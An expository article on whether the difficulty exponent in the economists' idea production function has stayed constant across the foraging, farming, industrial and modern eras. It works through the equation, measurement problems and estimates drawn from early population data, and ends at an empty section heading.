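# Whether returns to idea production are constant or change between economic eras

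## How economists model the production of ideas

Economists who study long-run growth treat new technology as something people produce. People put effort into finding ideas, and those ideas let the same land, labour and machinery yield more. The returns to idea production are the amount of progress that a given amount of effort produces. Many growth economists think these returns fall as technology advances, because people tend to find the easier ideas first. They use a single number, the difficulty exponent, to describe how fast the returns fall.

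Each further advance may require more research than the last. If so, the amount required may have grown at the same rate since the Stone Age, or at different rates for foragers, farmers, factory owners and modern laboratories. A constant rate throughout human history would be decent evidence that the difficulty lies in the ideas themselves. If the rate changed between eras, the institutions and people doing the research would be a more likely explanation, and there would be less reason to expect today's rate to hold once AI systems do the research.

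### Why ideas differ from other goods

In this literature, an idea is a set of instructions for turning existing things into something more useful. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Dissolving a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar in water, in the right proportions, makes a solution that saves children who would otherwise die of dehydration from diarrhoea. The salts are a rival good, since a spoonful that goes to one child cannot go to another, but the recipe is nonrival, since any number of parents can follow it at once. People can still stop others from using an idea, through a patent or secrecy, which is why the economist Paul Romer called technology a nonrival but partially excludable good in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1989).

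A firm that wants to make twice as many computers can build a second factory like the first, with equivalent workers and materials. Both factories can use the same design because ideas are nonrival. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, and a firm that also improves the design gets more than double.

The same property ties everyone's income to the total stock of ideas. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for a spreadsheet program can make a million workers more productive. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) argues that more people looking for ideas means more ideas, which raise income per person across the whole population that can use them. Luxembourg relies on ideas from other countries, so the model should cover the population within which ideas circulate, which is close to the whole world today but was much smaller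 for most of the past. People can also lose ideas, as they lost Roman concrete, and the standard equation has no term for this loss.

### The equation, term by term

The idea production function relates the growth of technology to the effort that people put into it and to the level that technology has already reached:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the technology level, meaning how much output a given set of inputs yields. Economists usually measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. If the same land, workers and ploughs produce 10% more grain, A has risen by 10%. However, TFP is a residual, and some of what it includes has little to do with ideas. For example, TFP in Italy and Spain declined for two decades, which Jones attributes to misallocation, meaning that labour and capital were not used where they would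 be most productive.

R is research effort, the labour or resources that go into finding new ideas. For a modern economy, economists can count researchers, or divide research spending by what a researcher earns. Even then, it can be hard to decide which research to include. Bloom, Jones and colleagues left the price of light out of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), although it was otherwise an attractive case, because they did not know how to build a series that covered all the relevant research. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper (quoted in Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024). For a foraging band there is nothing to count except people, so work on early eras generally uses population as a proxy for R.

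λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent: the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research effort at one moment rises by 1%. If twice as many smiths try to make better iron this year, some of them will hit on the same trick. With λ at 1 there is no such waste. With λ at 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the rate of progress.

β (beta) is the difficulty exponent, the number at issue. It is the percentage fall in growth per unit of research effort when the technology level rises by 1%. Jones has used two notations over the years, and his other exponent, φ (phi), applies to absolute additions to A instead of percentage growth. The conversion is β = 1 − φ. Take φ = 0.5, which makes β also 0.5: existing knowledge does help the next inventor, though by too little to keep percentage growth going at constant effort. When β is above 1, φ is negative, and even a step of fixed absolute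 size costs more than it used to.

The efficiency multiplier, θ (theta), covers everything else that makes a unit of effort more or less productive at a given technology level, such as writing, microscopes, patent law, or norms about whether apprentices may contradict their masters.

Much of the difficulty in comparing eras is telling θ and β apart, since economists can observe neither. At best, they can observe growth and research effort, and use them to calculate research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Research productivity may fall because A has risen and β is positive, because R has risen and λ is below 1 (so that researchers make each other less productive), or because θ has fallen, say through worse funding rules. If θ falls by 1% every time A rises by 1%, an economist who assumes that θ is constant will overestimate β by 1. The same assumption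 will lead the economist to underestimate β if θ rises with A, for example because each advance brings better tools and schools.

A smaller problem is that β depends on how technology is measured. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the level of AI technology has no natural units, so data determine β only up to a scale factor. TFP does have a natural scale, since 1% more TFP means 1% more output from the same inputs. But measuring technology by the square of TFP would double the measured growth rate and halve β. A comparison between eras therefore has to use the same measure of technology throughout.

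### If research effort never changes

When R and θ are constant, the sign of β determines the path of technology. The table shows how many years technology (A) takes to double, and then to double again, if it starts out growing at 1% a year.

| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Growth rate over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 59 years | 41 years | Rises; A becomes infinite after 200 years |
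| 0 | 69 years | 69 years | Constant |
| 1 | 100 years | 200 years | Falls |
| 3.1 | 244 years | about 2,100 years | Falls steeply |

If β is below zero, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier, so growth accelerates and the model goes to infinity at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field treats these infinities as forecasts. Something outside the model must take over before that date, but the curve may still fit well for a long time until then.

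If β is exactly zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever. Romer's 1990 version of the equation assumes this and also sets λ to 1, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones replaced it in 1995 with a version that allows a positive β, because research had expanded exponentially while productivity growth had stayed roughly level.

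When β is above zero, progress under a fixed research effort continues without limit but keeps slowing. At β = 3.1, each doubling of the technology level takes eight or nine times as long as the one before. People would hardly notice any technological change after the first few centuries.

### If research effort grows

In practice research effort has not stayed fixed. Suppose it grows at a steady rate. Growth in R pushes the growth rate of technology up by λ% for every 1% of extra effort, and the rise in A pulls it down by β% for every 1% of extra technology. The growth rate stays constant only when the two balance:

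λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives the formula for steady growth:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the percentage rise in technology that a 1% rise in research effort sustains in the long run. The long-run growth rate does not depend on θ. Better institutions raise the level of technology at any given date and speed up growth for a while, but after a one-time improvement, growth gradually returns to r times the growth rate of research effort.

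If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, close to the value of about 3 that Jones gives for the American economy, then doubling the technology level shrinks the term A^(−β) by a factor of 2^3.1, or about 8.6. Research effort therefore has to be about 8.6 times as large to keep technology growing at the old rate. The next doubling raises the required effort by another factor of 8.6, to roughly 74 times the original. A constant β means that every doubling multiplies the required effort by the same factor, whether the technology is stone blades or jet engines.

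The returns parameter r here is 1 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.32, so research effort that grows by 3% a year will sustain technology growth of just under 1% a year. At that rate, A takes a little over seventy years to double. Effort grows about 8.6-fold in that time, which matches the increase that β = 3.1 implies for one doubling. Duplication of research raises the effort required. If λ were 0.5 and β still 3.1, a single doubling of technology would need a 74-fold increase in effort.

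Dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort is thus a quick way to estimate r, but it works only once an economy has settled into steady growth, which can take a long time. Jones calculates how long growth would take to fall halfway from 2% a year to a long-run rate of 1%. It would reach 1.5% in 14 years if β = 3, but would take 203 years if β = 0.2, which is longer than the whole industrial era. This method also estimates only the ratio of λ to β, so it can't show whether a change in r between two eras came from λ or β.

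### The four eras and the limits on growth

Historians of growth commonly divide the human past into a foraging era, which lasted until people began to farm some 12,000 years ago; a farming era; an industrial era, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century; and a modern era, which began roughly at the end of the nineteenth. The boundaries are approximate, and regions crossed them at different times. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. These figures come from reconstructions of world output, which are little better than educated guesses for the early millennia.

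Foragers lived in small groups with limited contact, and few were alive to produce ideas because the supply of wild food limited their population. Farming removed that limit, but the supply of cultivable land then limited population instead. On the usual account, both eras had Malthusian economies, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until income per person falls back to near subsistence.

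The mechanism depends on the fixed-factor share, α (alpha), the share of production that depends on inputs nobody can expand, chiefly land. If α is one third, a better plough that raises output by 1% at first makes everyone 1% richer. More children survive, the population grows, and the same land must feed more people. Each 1% increase in population lowers income per person by about a third of a percent, so the gain is gone once the population has grown by 3%. The lasting effect of the better plough is a larger population, which is why economists try to infer the technology of early eras from population size.

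More people also means more potential inventors. Davidson describes the result as a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Research effort in such an economy rises along with A, so growth can speed up over the centuries even with a positive β, provided that the extra inventors outweigh the extra difficulty of finding new ideas.

In the industrial era, output began to grow faster than population. Population still rose quickly as production grew, but income per person also climbed for generations without falling back. Land limited production less, while machines, fuel and people able to improve them mattered more. More output had led to more people and therefore more inventors, but this feedback loop broke in the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Families in the richest countries had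 fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year, as one would expect if extra output had stopped producing extra inventors. The timing fits well, but this is only one match of dates, and other things also changed in those decades.

In this framework, the supply of researchers limits modern growth. Rich countries have increased that supply faster than their populations by moving a larger share of people into research. In Jones's rough accounts for the United States since the 1950s, that shift contributed about 0.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in income per person, better schooling 0.5, and population growth only 0.3. Of these three sources, only population growth can continue indefinitely, because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100% and years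 of schooling are limited by lifespan.

AI forecasters have adopted the equation because software that does research would restore the feedback from technology to research effort. Better AI would add to that effort directly, without requiring more births. If effort rises in proportion to the technology level, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply this test to fully automated AI research.

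## What it would mean for returns to stay constant

Economists can mean three things when they call the returns to research constant. The first is that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers keeps producing the same percentage growth. The second is that the difficulty exponent, β, is constant, so every doubling of technology raises the required effort by the same factor. The third is that the efficiency multiplier, θ, is constant, so institutions, tools and talent help research as much as before. People often confuse these claims, but evidence against constant research productivity may not be evidence against a constant exponent.

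### Why research productivity falls when the exponent is constant

Bloom and colleagues tested whether research productivity is constant, as Romer's version of the idea production function implies. They found that it had fallen in almost every case they examined, and by a factor of 41 for the US economy since the 1930s.

A constant positive β predicts that research productivity will fall as technology advances. When λ is 1, research productivity equals θ × A^(−β), so if θ is fixed, it falls by about β% for each 1% rise in technology. If β is 3.1 and technology grows by 1.5% a year, research productivity falls by about 4.65% a year and halves every 15 years, even though β and θ stay constant. It would stay level only if θ grew by 4.65% a year or β were zero.

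The rate at which research productivity falls is a poor guide to β, because it also depends on how fast technology is growing. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for computer chips, faster than the 5.3% for the economy as a whole. Yet their β for chips is only 0.2, the lowest positive value in their study, because the number of transistors per chip was growing by about 35% a year. They suggest that demand for better chips drew in researchers so quickly that the industry reached harder problems faster than any other.

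Research productivity can also fall when β is zero. In one family of growth models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products, and researchers spread out across them. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate. Total research effort has risen, so research productivity for the whole economy falls, even though no single product has become harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues studied individual crops and firms partly to check for this, and found that research productivity was falling at those levels too.

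Comparing returns between eras mainly means comparing the exponent β. A society with printing presses might have a higher multiplier than a society without them, and get ten times as many ideas from the same effort. The two would still have the same β if each further doubling of technology required 8.6 times the effort in both.

### The units problem

Economists have estimated β from population, from TFP and from the density of computer chips. These estimates are on different scales, and the choice of scale changes the answer.

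Suppose that one economist measures technology as A and another measures it as B = A^k, where k is some fixed positive number. When A grows by 1%, B grows by k%, so:

growth rate of B = k × growth rate of A = k × θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Since A = B^(1/k), the last term equals B^(−β/k), and the equation becomes:

growth rate of B = (k × θ) × R^λ × B^(−β/k)

This is the same idea production function with a difficulty exponent of β/k instead of β. The duplication exponent λ is unchanged, so the returns parameter r = λ/β becomes k times as large. The two economists therefore report different exponents even though they agree on every fact about the economy.

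The scales in common use differ enough for this to matter. In a Malthusian economy, income per person is proportional to A × N^(−α), where N is population and α is the fixed-factor share. If income stays at subsistence, population must be proportional to A^(1/α), which is A³ when α is one third. Output per worker in a modern economy follows another scale, because better technology also leads firms to install more machinery. In the standard case, which Philippon (2022) works through in *Additive Growth*, output per worker eventually grows in proportion to TFP raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − capital's share of income). With a capital share of 0.3, that power is about 1.43. The table shows how a β of 3.1 changes with the scale.

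| Measure of technology | Relation to TFP | β |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | A | 3.1 |
| Output per worker, once machinery has caught up | A^1.43 | 2.2 |
| Population of a Malthusian economy, α = 1/3 | A³ | 1.0 |

An economic historian who gets a β of 1 from ancient population figures and a macroeconomist who gets 3.1 from modern TFP may have measured the same difficulty exponent. But if both found a β of 2, the exponent would have changed by a factor of three between the two eras.

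Chip density is harder to convert into usefulness, since nobody knows how much more useful a chip becomes when its transistor count doubles. If usefulness rises only with the fourth root of the transistor count, a β of 0.2 for density is equivalent to a β of 0.8 for usefulness. So the low figure for chips does not by itself show that returns diminish more slowly for chip designers than for corn breeders.

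Converting every estimate to TFP mostly solves the problem if k is known and stable. But k may not be stable, because land's share of production fell as economies industrialised, which changed the relation between population and technology. An economist who used a single k throughout could then find a change in β that came only from the conversion.

### How a drifting multiplier changes the estimate

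Even on a single scale, an economist can mistake a slow change in θ for a different β. In steady growth, rising difficulty has to offset any growth in θ as well as the growth in effort, so:

β = (λ × growth rate of R + growth rate of θ) ÷ growth rate of A

Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 4.65% a year, technology grows by 1.5% a year, and λ is 1. An economist who assumes that θ is fixed will estimate β as 4.65 ÷ 1.5, or 3.1. But if the average quality of researchers falls by 1% a year, because a growing profession has to recruit less able people, the true β is 3.65 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.4. A doubling of technology then makes the next step 5.4 times as hard, not 8.6. If instead better instruments raise θ by 1% a year, the true β is about 3.8, even though growth and headcount are the same in all three cases.

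Bloom and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of college graduates, so a less able researcher who earns less also counts for less. Any fall in talent that shows up in pay is therefore counted in R and doesn't change θ. They concede that the adjustment is imperfect, because the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college, but they got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead. Later studies address whether researcher quality has in fact fallen. The wage adjustment also doesn't capture changes that affect all researchers at once, such as slower grant committees or faster computers.

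The error is likely to be far worse for early eras. Ignoring changes in θ makes the estimate of β wrong by the growth rate of θ divided by the growth rate of technology (A), which was extremely low for most of history. To shift the estimate by 1, θ has to grow by 1.5% a year if technology grows at that rate, but by only 0.03% a year if technology grows that slowly. The spread of writing could plausibly have raised θ by 0.03% a year, which is about a third over a thousand years.

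Economists may not be able to separate changes in θ from the effect of A^(−β) in smooth data. If θ always changes in proportion to some power of A, the two merge into a single term, and an economist can estimate only their combined exponent from data on growth and effort. Separating them requires independent evidence about θ, or an episode in which θ changed while technology stayed about the same.

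### Percentages or absolute steps

Much of the argument over whether ideas are getting harder to find is about how to measure progress. *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* (Clancy, 2023) illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, starting from roughly 100 bushels, while agricultural research, by Clancy's account, stayed roughly constant. The annual gain therefore fell from 1.5% of the yield to about 1.0%. Returns to research were roughly constant if progress is measured in bushels, but fell if it is measured in percentage growth.

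The economist Brad DeLong raised the objection in *Should-Read* (2017), soon after the first version of the Bloom study appeared. He accepted that progress had become harder on the study's own measure, which compares the level of research effort with percentage gains in technology, but asked why that measure should be the benchmark. He was not surprised that an innovation now adds less to people's well-being, because they are already so much richer.

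The two sides disagree about which value of β means that ideas are no harder to find than before. If effort and θ are constant, the absolute increase in technology each year is proportional to A^(1−β). When β is 0, percentage growth is constant and the annual increases get larger. When β is 1, the increases are constant and percentage growth declines, as in Clancy's version of the corn data. Between 0 and 1, ideas are getting harder to find by the percentage standard and easier by the absolute one. Above 1, they are getting harder to find by both, so the two sides would agree about an economy with a β of 3.1.

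Counting the transistors added each year, instead of their percentage growth, greatly changes the result for chips. Research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while a transistor count that doubles every two years rises about three-million-fold over that period. The number of transistors added per year for each researcher therefore rose more than 100,000-fold. Philippon reports that Alexey Guzey and co-authors made this point against the Bloom study.

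Neither position implies that β changes over time. Someone who counts bushels and someone who counts percentages can both accept that β for corn has always been 1.

For corn, the choice of research data matters even more than the choice of benchmark. Clancy's constant figure is for American agricultural research as a whole. Bloom and colleagues counted only research on corn, and found that it rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 if they included just the breeding and engineering of seeds, or about fivefold if they added research on crop protection. These counts give a β for corn of 7.2 and 4.5 respectively. If they are right about research effort, each researcher was adding far fewer bushels by 2009, and corn became harder to improve by either benchmark.

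Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea is convenient, and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They measured ideas as percentage improvements because growth theory is about sustained percentage growth in living standards. For medicine, they instead counted years of life saved, because life expectancy in the United States has risen linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. They found that research productivity fell by this measure too.

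The units problem gives another reason to prefer percentages. If β is 0 on one scale, it is 0 on every scale of the form A^k, because changing the scale from A to A^k divides β by k. But a β of 1 for TFP becomes 0.7 for output per worker, so constant absolute steps in TFP are growing steps in output per worker. Anyone who uses absolute steps as the benchmark therefore has to explain why their scale is the right one. The natural unit for a whole economy is less obvious than it is for a farmer, who can use bushels per acre.

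A third option is to count something closer to the ideas themselves, such as patents. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms' patents per unit of research have been increasing. Patenting is about as strongly associated with growth in a firm's labour productivity as it was four decades ago, but the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. This evidence suggests that the returns to research have not fallen and that something else has slowed growth. However, a patent can cover an advance of any size, and firms may have started to patent smaller ones.

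### Additive growth and its breaks

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon makes the most ambitious case for absolute steps by applying the idea to the whole economy. He argues that TFP grows linearly for generations at a time, not exponentially. US TFP since 1947 has risen each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level, not of its current level. After forty years TFP has doubled, so the same step is about half as large in percentage terms. If growth is linear, we should expect the well-known slowdown in productivity growth.

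To test this, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American data for 1947–1983 and used each to forecast 1984–2019. The straight line came close, while the exponential overshot badly. The straight line also gave better ten-year forecasts for all 23 countries in a sample going back to 1890. According to a critique summarised by a commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, exponentials do better over longer periods, and the good linear fit in recent data has more to do with assumptions about random errors than with the shape of growth.

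Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) partly answered this in *Is Growth Additive?* (the first author is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the equation). They modelled the errors explicitly and gave the additive model a prior probability of only 10%. American data up to about 1970 hardly changed that probability, but by the end of the sample in 2022 it had risen close to 100%. The result held when they let the size of the random shocks change over time. The additive model also outperformed the exponential one in almost all of 23 countries with data since 1950, often by a wider margin than in the United States, and the later version of *Is Growth Additive?* describes international TFP as inconsistent with exponential growth. The evidence for straight-line growth is good, though most of it comes from the past half-century.

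Over longer periods, a single straight line does not fit TFP. Philippon finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1933, and after each one TFP rises in larger increments. The table gives these increments on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1.

| Period | Country | Annual step | Step as a share of TFP at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
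| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

If research effort was constant within each period, straight-line growth means that β was 1 in every period and each step equaled θ × R^λ. The steps would jump to a larger size and stay there if θ or R suddenly rose while β did not change. On this reading, the breaks support a constant exponent and count against a constant multiplier.

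An economist who overlooked the breaks would get a very different answer. Between 1650 and 1933, TFP rose a little over fourfold, from about 0.4 to 1.75, while the growth rate at the start of each period rose more than ninefold, from 0.35% to 3.3%. Fitting one curve with constant effort and a constant θ to those two points gives a β of about −1.5, which would imply that each discovery made the next one easier, even though the exponent within each period would still have been 1.

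Research effort was not constant, of course, and allowing for its growth raises β. If technology advances in equal steps while effort increases, difficulty must be rising fast enough to cancel the extra effort and also to slow the percentage growth rate. With a constant θ, this works out as:

β = 1 + λ × growth rate of R ÷ growth rate of A

If we treat the earlier figures of 4.65% and 1.5% as averages, β would be 4.1. Jones and colleagues instead infer from the straight line alone that Charles Jones's φ is close to zero, which makes β about 1. This inference holds only if the effort behind TFP has barely grown since the 1930s. They point out that formal research spending doesn't capture much of what people do to innovate, so the true increase may be smaller than the measured one. Still, it would be surprising if effort had not grown at all. They also acknowledge that additive growth does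 not explain why having so many more researchers has not sped up progress.

The breaks may not be changes in θ, either. Philippon attributes them to general purpose technologies, inventions such as electric power that make many other inventions more useful. But electric power came from earlier ideas. If economists treat it as an outside improvement in θ, they leave out one of the main ways knowledge helps produce more knowledge, and their estimate of β will be too high. If they treat it as part of A, the equation has to allow for rare, large gains, which a single smooth power of A may not do well.

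The early dates are also the weakest part of the evidence. The TFP series Philippon uses begins in 1890, so he inferred earlier British TFP from income per person, using assumptions he calls heroic. One is that working hours were constant. But rural families took up spinning, weaving and other cottage industries after 1650, so the break at that date may partly reflect longer hours. Income per person is a particularly bad guide to technology in a Malthusian economy, where better technology eventually raises population rather than income per person.

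### Evidence for and against a constant exponent

The best support for a constant exponent would be similar estimates from different eras, all converted to the TFP scale and with θ allowed to differ between eras. The estimates will never match exactly, but a gap of 1 in β could be explained by a twofold change in θ for every doubling of technology. For example, if the farming era gave a β of 1 and the modern era gave 3, someone who held that the true value was always 1 would have to believe that modern research institutions, tools and talent became four times less effective each time technology doubled. A decline at that rate might be credible over one doubling, but hardly over five.

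Sudden changes are more informative than long, smooth trends. A reform or new instrument that raises θ once speeds up growth only for a while, whereas a fall in β lets the same growth in research effort sustain faster progress indefinitely. A burst of growth that faded would therefore be evidence for a constant β, and one that persisted without an acceleration in research effort would be evidence against it. If β is small, however, it may take more than a century to tell the two cases apart.

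A change of direction would be stronger evidence against a constant exponent. Bloom and colleagues found such a change in cancer research, where the years of life saved per publication rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. If β was fixed and positive, the rise could have happened only if θ improved in those years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may become easier to find at first and harder later. If whole economies behave the same way, an estimate of β from one era would be a poor guide to its value in the next.

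All of these tests assume that the research effort economists measure drives technology. Erdil and colleagues found very little statistical evidence that growth in the number of researchers produced the measured gains in American TFP. If effort does not drive technology, the ratio of their growth rates would not measure how hard ideas are to find, even if it were the same in two eras.

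## What population growth before 1800 implies

For the eras before 1800, economists can only guess at β from rough population figures. If the fixed-factor share was 0.3, the guesses run from below zero to about 4, and those figures are too poor to narrow the range much.

### From population to the difficulty exponent

In a Malthusian economy, technology rises in proportion to N^α, where N is population. With a fixed-factor share of 0.3, twice the population means that technology improved by 23%, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. In terms of growth rates:

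growth rate of N = growth rate of A ÷ α

If people spend a constant fraction of their time looking for better methods, R is proportional to N as well, and the idea production function becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × N^λ × A^(−β)

Now replace A with N^α and divide by α to get population growth. With the constants of proportionality absorbed into θ:

growth rate of N = (θ ÷ α) × N^(λ − αβ)

The power on N is the scale exponent:

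b = λ − αβ

Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 1.5. Doubling the population doubles the number of potential inventors. But supporting that population takes 23% better technology, which makes new ideas harder to find by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Population growth therefore speeds up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.37, or 1.46, which corresponds to b = 0.55.

Growth accelerates if b is above zero. For a positive β, this requires the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β, to exceed the fixed-factor share, α. This condition is fairly easy to meet because a small gain in technology supports a large increase in the number of inventors. If λ is 1, growth accelerates for any β below 3.3 when α is 0.3, and for any β below 10 when α is 0.1.

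To get β from population figures, economists can rearrange the formula as β = (λ − b) ÷ α, but they have to assume values for λ and α because the figures only give b. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) points out that b equals 1 when λ is 1 and β is 0, but also when λ is 0, β is −3 and α is one third. In the second case, population has no effect on invention, and technological progress speeds up by itself.

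Kremer rejected a β of −3 because technology would then have grown eight times as fast once productivity doubled in the decades after the Second World War. This argument uses modern growth to rule out a value of β in ancient times, so it works only if β stayed the same. Kremer admitted that β could have been about −3 until recently and risen since, but he thought this less plausible than a model in which invention requires people. His comparison of societies that had no contact with each other is better evidence that population matters.

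### Estimates of the scale exponent

Kremer's simplest model has a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so population growth should be proportional to population. To test this, he used world population figures from one million BCE to 1990 to calculate the average growth rate between each date and the next. He then estimated the exponent on population, b, that best matched those growth rates, giving more weight to longer intervals because their averages are less noisy. With data up to 1960, just before world population growth levelled off, b was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Including the next two decades lowered it to 1.03. Without the weights, the two estimates were 0.91 and 1.43. He advised treating all four estimates with caution, because a wide range of exponents fitted the data almost equally well.

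The economist David Roodman objected to Kremer's statistical method. A plague or a run of good centuries changes the population from which all later growth starts, but Kremer's method treats each interval's error as if it had no effect on later intervals. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) used a model in which every random shock feeds into later growth. He fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE and got a b of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Other choices of dates gave values between 0.43 and 0.63. He also tested both methods on simulated histories with a known b, and his method's estimates were much less scattered than those from Kremer's.

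Both series include the industrial era, when the world stopped being Malthusian. Ben Garfinkel wanted to know whether growth had been accelerating before then. In a discussion of his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reports fitting the same kind of equation to population figures that stop at 1700. His confidence interval for b ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth.

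The table converts these estimates into values of β with the formula β = (1 − b) ÷ α, assuming that λ is 1. Kremer, Roodman and Garfinkel did not make this conversion.

| Estimate | Data | b | β if α = 0.3 | β if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | World population, 1 million BCE to 1960 | 1.22 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Garfinkel | World population, up to 1700 | −0.2 to 0.5 | 1.7 to 4.0 | 5 to 12 |

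Roodman's row uses output in place of population. This is a tolerable approximation for most of the period, because income per person in his series rises only from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $712 in 1820 (in 1990 dollars), so nearly all the growth in output came from population growth. After 1820 the approximation is poor, because output rose about 100-fold and population only sevenfold. A third of his dates fall in or after 1820, and he weights the oldest figures only a third as heavily as modern ones. He got nearly the same b, 0.56, when he used population instead of output, but that series also runs to the present. His estimate therefore partly reflects the industrial era, to which the Malthusian formula does not apply.

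Garfinkel's estimate is the only one limited to the years before 1800, and it is also the least precise. At a fixed-factor share of 0.3, his range for β includes the modern value of 3.1. It also comes close to Roodman's 1.5, so the two estimates are roughly consistent. Kremer's negative β is harder to reconcile with either.

All these values depend heavily on λ, which was below 1 if early inventors often repeated each other's work. That seems likely when news travelled on foot, but nobody has measured it. With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.3, Roodman's estimate gives a β of about −0.2 instead of 1.5, and Garfinkel's gives 0 to 2.3.

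Roodman's own conversion gives a β of about 0.8. He describes this as roughly constant returns, meaning that a given amount of output spent on research raises TFP by about the same absolute amount at any level of technology. His figure is lower than the 1.5 in the table because he does not hold income at subsistence. He assumes that people reinvest output in every input to production, and that no input is fixed. These assumptions are reasonable for an economy already taking off, but not for a village in 3000 BCE.

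### Whether the modern exponent fits the early record

The same formula can be used in reverse to calculate how fast population growth should have accelerated if the modern β of 3.1 had always held. With λ at 1, b is 0.07 if the fixed-factor share is 0.3, and 0.69 if it is 0.1.

In Kremer's series, population rose about 225-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800, and its growth rate rose about 130-fold, from 0.0045% to 0.58% a year. Over that period, a b of 0.07 would have raised the growth rate by less than half, while a b of 0.69 would have raised it about 42-fold. Land's share of production therefore mostly determines whether the modern exponent could have produced anything like the recorded acceleration.

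Roodman thinks falling returns to research are compatible with accelerating growth. In his illustrative economy, capital, labour and skills each have a share of 0.3, and natural resources have 0.1. Better technology raises output, and people use some of the extra output to build equipment, raise children and teach them. Natural resources are the only input that cannot grow, so growth accelerates for any β below 10. He recalculated the modern β with research effort measured in output instead of researchers and got 4.0, far below 10.

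Garfinkel is less convinced. He warns in his essay that the model may stop predicting acceleration if economists estimate one of its key parameters from more recent data. For example, a β of 3.1 implies an r of 0.32, which is just too low for growth to accelerate if land's share is one third.

A share of 0.1 seems too small for a farming economy. Roodman took several of his shares from studies of modern economies, which have far more machinery and schooling per acre. Kremer called one third a generous estimate for land. He reasoned that landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop, and that even very poor economies needed people to process food and make clothes and shelter. The share for farmers was probably between 0.1 and one third. For foragers, who could not plant more food when they ran short, it may well have been higher. A change in the fixed-factor share,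 α, between eras changes b even when β is constant. With β at 1.5 and λ at 1, a share of 0.6 for foragers would give a b of 0.1, and a share of 0.3 for farmers would give 0.55. Growth would then respond much more strongly to population after the switch to farming, even though ideas had become no easier to find.

The early record could also be consistent with a β near 3 if the supply of land was not fixed. Garfinkel argues that Kremer's model overstates the role of innovation in early growth, citing China between 200 and 1800, where much of the growth came from new crops and from farmers terracing hills and turning marshes into rice paddies. If farmland grows half as fast as population, technology needs to rise only half as much to feed each additional person. This lowers the effective α from 0.3 to 0.15, so Roodman's b of 0.55 implies a β of 3.0.

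The efficiency multiplier, θ, may also have risen with population. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets's argument that denser populations make each inventor more productive, through closer contact and more specialisation. If θ rises by 0.48% for every 1% rise in population, Roodman's b is consistent with a β of 3.1, even with α at 0.3 and land fixed. Over the 225-fold increase in population between 10,000 BCE and 1800, θ would have had to rise about 13-fold. People invented writing, cities, schools and printing in that time, so a rise of that size doesn't seem outlandish. But we can't check it, and the population figures would look the same if θ had stayed constant and β had been 1.5.

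Kremer tried to get around the problem by assuming that λ and β were the same throughout history. He solved for the values that gave both a b of 1 before the industrial era and steady growth after it, and got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. But for the modern period he divided TFP growth of 2% a year by population growth of 1% a year, which makes r equal to 2. Research effort has grown much faster than population. If r is 0.32 and land's share is one third, his two equations have no sensible solution. The exponent could still be constant if θ changed or if b was well below 1.

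### The quality of the population figures

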